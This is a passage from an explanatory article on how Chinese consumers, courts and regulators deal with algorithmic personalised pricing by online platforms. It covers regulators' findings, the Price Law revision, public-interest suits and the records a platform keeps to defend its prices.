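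A customer can sometimes sue to make a regulator act on a small complaint. In the SPC's Guiding Case 77, Luo Rongrong had paid a telecom company 20 yuan for a SIM card and reported the charge to the price bureau in Ji'an, Jiangxi province. The bureau replied without deciding anything. The court held that Luo could sue because he had reported a breach of his own rights, and it ordered the bureau to deal with the report properly. The traveller is in the same position if she reports her own booking, but probably not if she reports a platform she has never used.

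### Using a regulator's findings in court

Chinese courts presume that a public body's official documents are true in what they record, provided the body acted within its powers and there is no strong enough evidence to the contrary. A penalty decision can therefore establish much of what a customer would otherwise need an expert report to prove. If the decision finds that a platform added a loyalty surcharge between March and June, a customer who booked in May only has to show that she was charged it, but one who booked in August still has to show that the platform was adding it then.

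The regulator's decision may also not resolve the question she needs answered. A regulator can fine a platform for unclear coupon terms without deciding whether the resulting price difference was unreasonable. In that case, the investigation file may be more useful to her than the decision, and she can ask the court to obtain it if the regulator won't show it to her. If the regulator takes no action, the platform will very likely point this out, but the court can still find for her on better evidence.

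A consumer who waits for a decision on her complaint takes a risk, because the platform may delete its logs in the meantime. The three-year limit for a civil claim is less of a worry, since it restarts when she requests a refund through a body with power to handle the dispute. She can complain first and sue later, as long as somebody secures the evidence early.

### How regulators enforce the platform pricing rules

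The December 2025 rules are valid for five years from April 2026, according to China Policy's *Beijing releases new rules to regulate internet platform pricing behaviour*. They require each platform to set up a price compliance system, and each agency supervises platforms within its own field. Bird & Bird say an agency may waive the penalty for a minor breach if the business corrects it promptly and it causes no harm.

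That exemption suits a platform that forgets to display its coupon conditions for two hours. It is hard to apply to a surcharge that 5,000 people have already paid, even if staff remove it the next morning. The platform should refund customers before the regulator asks, and then argue that no harm remains.

The rules probably do little to increase fines. Chinese ministries have only narrow powers to create their own penalties, so the statute that the platform broke normally sets the amount. The rules clearly forbid hidden price differences between consumers, but the Price Law, which has the most obvious fine for price discrimination, does not cover consumers.

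SAMR's spokesman said on 20 September 2026 that it would push ahead with the rules and draft a system of "price supervisors" to make companies take responsibility for compliance, Securities Times reported. If the supervisors are company employees, their effectiveness will depend largely on whether they can stop a profitable release.

### The Price Law revision

The revision had not passed by mid-November 2026, so it has no effective date. Yicai reported that the State Council approved a draft amendment in principle on 16 October and decided to send it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. On 11 November a commentary in Economic Daily still called it a draft. The Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times but can pass a partial amendment after one or two readings if there is broad agreement.

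The planning agency and SAMR published an earlier draft of the Pricing Law amendment in July 2025 and took comments until 23 August. LexisNexis' *Two Departments Seek Comments on the Pricing Law* (2025) lists the draft's main subjects as government-set prices, the tests for unfair pricing, and legal liability. One new sentence would ban unfair pricing that relies on data, algorithms, technology or platform rules, according to China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition*. The draft would also raise penalties. Meng Yanbei, a law professor at Renmin University, told China Daily that the amendment responds directly to loyal customers paying more because platforms know their habits.

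The sentence on algorithms forbids using them to price unfairly, but a neighbouring clause defines unfair pricing, so whether the sentence would help those customers depends on that clause's final wording. If the definition of price discrimination still protects only other businesses, a tourist charged more for being a loyal customer would have to argue that the prices were misleading, as she does now. The 2025 draft did rework the rules on discrimination, and Meng evidently reads the new rules as covering consumers.

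However, the revision is aimed mainly at prices that are too low, not at overcharging. At the October meeting the State Council spoke mostly of "disorderly" low-price competition, meaning sales below cost that drive out rivals. Economic Daily complains of platforms whose algorithms force merchants to match the lowest price. In July, SAMR official Tang Kexin said the amendment would refine the rules on dumping and other unfair pricing, add enforcement tools and improve the liability rules, Beijing News reported. The new tools and liability rules would help the traveller, but an agency busy with low prices may not give much time to her complaint about a high one.

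### Official action since late 2024

On 24 November 2024 the internet regulator, SAMR and two ministries began a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms, including price discrimination. It ran until 14 February 2025. The campaign notice told platforms not to charge different prices for the same product according to a user's age, occupation or level of spending. It also told them to state who qualifies for a coupon and how many exist, and not to conceal the real reason for a refusal with messages such as "you came too late". Customers can hardly detect this concealment themselves, because a false "sold out" message looks the same as a true one.

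The campaign began with companies checking their own systems, and the authorities then verified those checks. This approach can change many apps quickly, but it does not produce a reasoned decision that a customer could show to a judge.

The large penalties that followed were for other reasons. Xinhua reported that in the first half of 2026 SAMR imposed fines and confiscated gains totalling 3.597 billion yuan from seven platforms, and penalised their legal representatives and food safety directors by another 19.69 million yuan. Those cases concerned "ghost" food deliveries, where platforms tolerated restaurants that were not what they appeared to be. The 5.179 billion yuan case against Trip.com concerned its treatment of hotels.

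SAMR dealt more directly with pricing algorithms when it supervised Huolala, an app for hiring vans and lorries. According to the same report, the company stopped using algorithms to push freight rates down and cut its average commission from about 11 per cent to about 9. SAMR puts the total saving at more than 1.3 billion yuan a year. These changes benefited drivers rather than customers whom the app had charged different prices.

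Earlier fines suggest that the traveller's complaint would threaten the platform more under the PIPL than under the present Price Law, if she can persuade the internet regulator that the breach is serious. In December 2020 SAMR fined JD.com, Tmall and Vipshop 500,000 yuan each over misleading prices, a trivial sum for companies of that size. In July 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for handling data unlawfully. It found, among other things, that Didi had analysed almost 54 billion records of passengers' travel intentions without clearly telling them. The case was not about fares, but a platform that profiles customers to set prices has to do much the same analysis.

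### Lawsuits in the public interest

One person's 80-yuan loss may not justify a lawsuit, but a lawsuit is justified when a million people each lose that much. Chinese law lets certain bodies sue for the public in such cases. The Consumer Law gives this right to the China Consumers Association and its provincial counterparts. Article 70 of the PIPL gives it to prosecutors, consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the internet regulator when a business violates the data rights of many people. Before prosecutors bring a civil case, they publish a notice and wait 30 days for another qualified body to come forward.

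Prosecutors can also put pressure on a market regulator in ways that an individual consumer cannot. If the regulator ignores a widespread overcharge, prosecutors can send it a formal recommendation, which it normally has two months to answer, and sue it if it still fails to act.

A case from Hangzhou shows how prosecutors have used these powers against a company over its algorithm, though the algorithm selected videos rather than setting prices. In 2020 the Yuhang district prosecutors sued the operator of a short-video app that had collected children's data without their guardians' proper consent. The app's algorithm sent videos of children to users who liked such videos, and one of those users found and abused children through the app. The company agreed in a settlement to change the app, apologise and pay 1.5 million yuan towards protecting children's data, and the Hangzhou Internet Court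 confirmed the settlement in March 2021. Prosecutors in Beijing meanwhile pressed the city's internet regulator to supervise the changes.

A similar suit over personalised prices could win an order covering every customer, which the traveller could not get by suing alone. She would be less likely to receive money from it, because the usual remedies under the SPC's rules on consumer public-interest suits are apologies and orders to stop the conduct. Customers who want their money back sue separately.

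If the court in the public-interest case has found that the business acted unlawfully, a customer harmed by the same conduct can rely on that finding in her own lawsuit unless the business disproves it. The business cannot rely in the same way on findings in its own favour. Only a judgment has this effect. A settlement like the one in Hangzhou may change the app sooner, but each customer must still prove the past overcharge herself.

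Consumer associations can also get platforms to sign commitments, which is easier than winning a judgment. Bird & Bird report that in late 2025 the Beijing Consumers Association had eight e-commerce platforms sign a commitment on the lawful use of AI. A platform that breaks such a commitment will find it harder to claim that it didn't know the rules.

### What Part Five asks of courts and regulators

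Part Five of the Opinions (Articles 21 to 24) covers how courts should prevent disputes, guide judges, and cooperate with other departments. According to People's Court Daily, courts are to work with industry regulators, mediators and experts, try mediation early, and use open hearings to show others how similar disputes are likely to end. Zhao says the public bodies involved are courts, internet regulators, police, prosecutors and market regulators.

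This could work quite well in a pricing case. Suppose 300 customers complain about the same loyalty surcharge. The market regulator has the platform's records, the court tries one typical claim, and a mediator uses the result to settle the other 299. That saves the customers from paying for 300 sets of evidence and the platform from going through 300 hearings.

The traveller cannot enforce any of this. The SPC issued the Opinions alone, and while it can tell judges to cooperate, it cannot order SAMR to open an investigation or hand over a file. Early mediation also has a disadvantage for everyone else. If platforms quietly repay each customer who looks likely to win, courts will publish few judgments on what "unreasonable" means, and the same Part of the Opinions relies on published cases to make judges consistent. A court that receives the first well-prepared pricing claim therefore has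 a good reason to try it rather than steer it to mediation.

### The records that can defend a price

People's Court Daily reports that the drafters also wanted the Opinions to push businesses to tighten their internal risk controls. Zhao expects technical records and responses to complaints to influence findings of liability. Six records matter most for a pricing algorithm.

| Record | Rule behind it | Allegation that it answers |
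|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | PIPL, Articles 55 and 56 | The business never considered the harm to customers |
| Algorithm filing | 2022 algorithm rules, Article 24 | The business hid its algorithm from the authorities |
| Published pricing rules | Platform pricing rules | Customers could not know why prices varied |
| Log of the inputs to each price | Only partly required, by the E-Commerce Law's duty to keep transaction records | The customer's profile raised the price |
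| Tests for unexplained differences | 2022 algorithm rules, Article 8, which requires regular reviews | The business carelessly let a surcharge continue |
| Complaints and replies | E-Commerce Law, Article 59, which requires a working complaints system | The business ignored warnings |

The PIPL requires a business to carry out the impact assessment before it uses personal data for automated decisions. The assessment must cover whether the purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how they affect individuals, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The business must keep the report for at least three years. In a useful assessment, a hotel platform would explain why its model needs booking history and what stops the model from charging regular guests more.

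An honest assessment can also hurt the business that wrote it. If a platform predicts in its assessment that regular guests will pay 30 yuan extra, then launches the model unchanged, the traveller has written evidence that the surcharge was deliberate. A vague assessment avoids this risk but does little to prove that the platform took care. The only safe course is for the platform to act on the assessment's findings.

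An algorithm filing has limited value as proof. Han Kun explains that the filing duty applies to recommendation services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, so a small hotel chain with its own pricing tool may have nothing to file. A large platform may file the algorithm that ranks hotels while a separate coupon system sets the discounts. Even a complete filing only describes how a system works and does not amount to official approval of its prices.

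Published pricing rules are a good defence only while they are accurate. If a business states on its website that prices vary with demand, but its log shows an adjustment for loyalty, the customer can use the rules as evidence of a false statement to support a fraud claim.

The log is usually the platform's best defence. An entry for the traveller's room might show the time, the rooms left, the model version, a public price of 520 yuan, an extra 60 yuan for demand, and no coupon. If her colleague's entry shows the same 580 yuan less an 80-yuan coupon for first bookings, the platform can use the two entries to explain the gap. The platform should also record which personal data the system read, because otherwise it cannot show that her history did not affect the price.

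No single rule clearly requires all of this. Businesses must keep transaction records for three years, but those records may contain only the final price. The Cybersecurity Law requires them to keep network logs for at least six months, but these may record logins and security incidents without recording coupons. Storage cost is a poor reason to keep less, because at one kilobyte per quoted price, ten million quotes a day come to about 11 terabytes over three years, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Three years may be too short, because the time limit for a claim generally starts when the customer learns of the harm, not when she books.

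Privacy is a better objection. The PIPL requires businesses to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and a three-year record of how each guest searches could harm that guest if it leaked. A platform can reduce the conflict by storing only the data that affected the price, replacing names with codes, and keeping the log away from its marketing staff.

A platform that hosts other sellers also needs records about them. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires it to act when it finds unfair practices, keep the relevant records and notify the authorities, according to the Shanghai government's *Lawmakers adopt revised law on fair market practices* (2025). If a hotel advertises a false discount through the platform, these records can help the platform answer a claim that it knew and did nothing.

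Businesses are most likely to neglect records of tests. Since May 2025, a company that holds the personal data of more than 10 million people has had to audit its data handling at least every two years, but a model that changes weekly goes through about 104 versions in that time. Businesses should therefore test each release. Suppose staff reprice 10,000 recent bookings with a neutral customer history and find that 9,500 prices stay the same. Of the 500 that change, coupons open to everyone explain 300 and real cancellation costs explain 150, leaving 50 unexplained. The platform should trace those 50, correct the model, repay the customers and keep a dated note of each step. If it files the result and does nothing, the test record proves that it knew about the unexplained prices.
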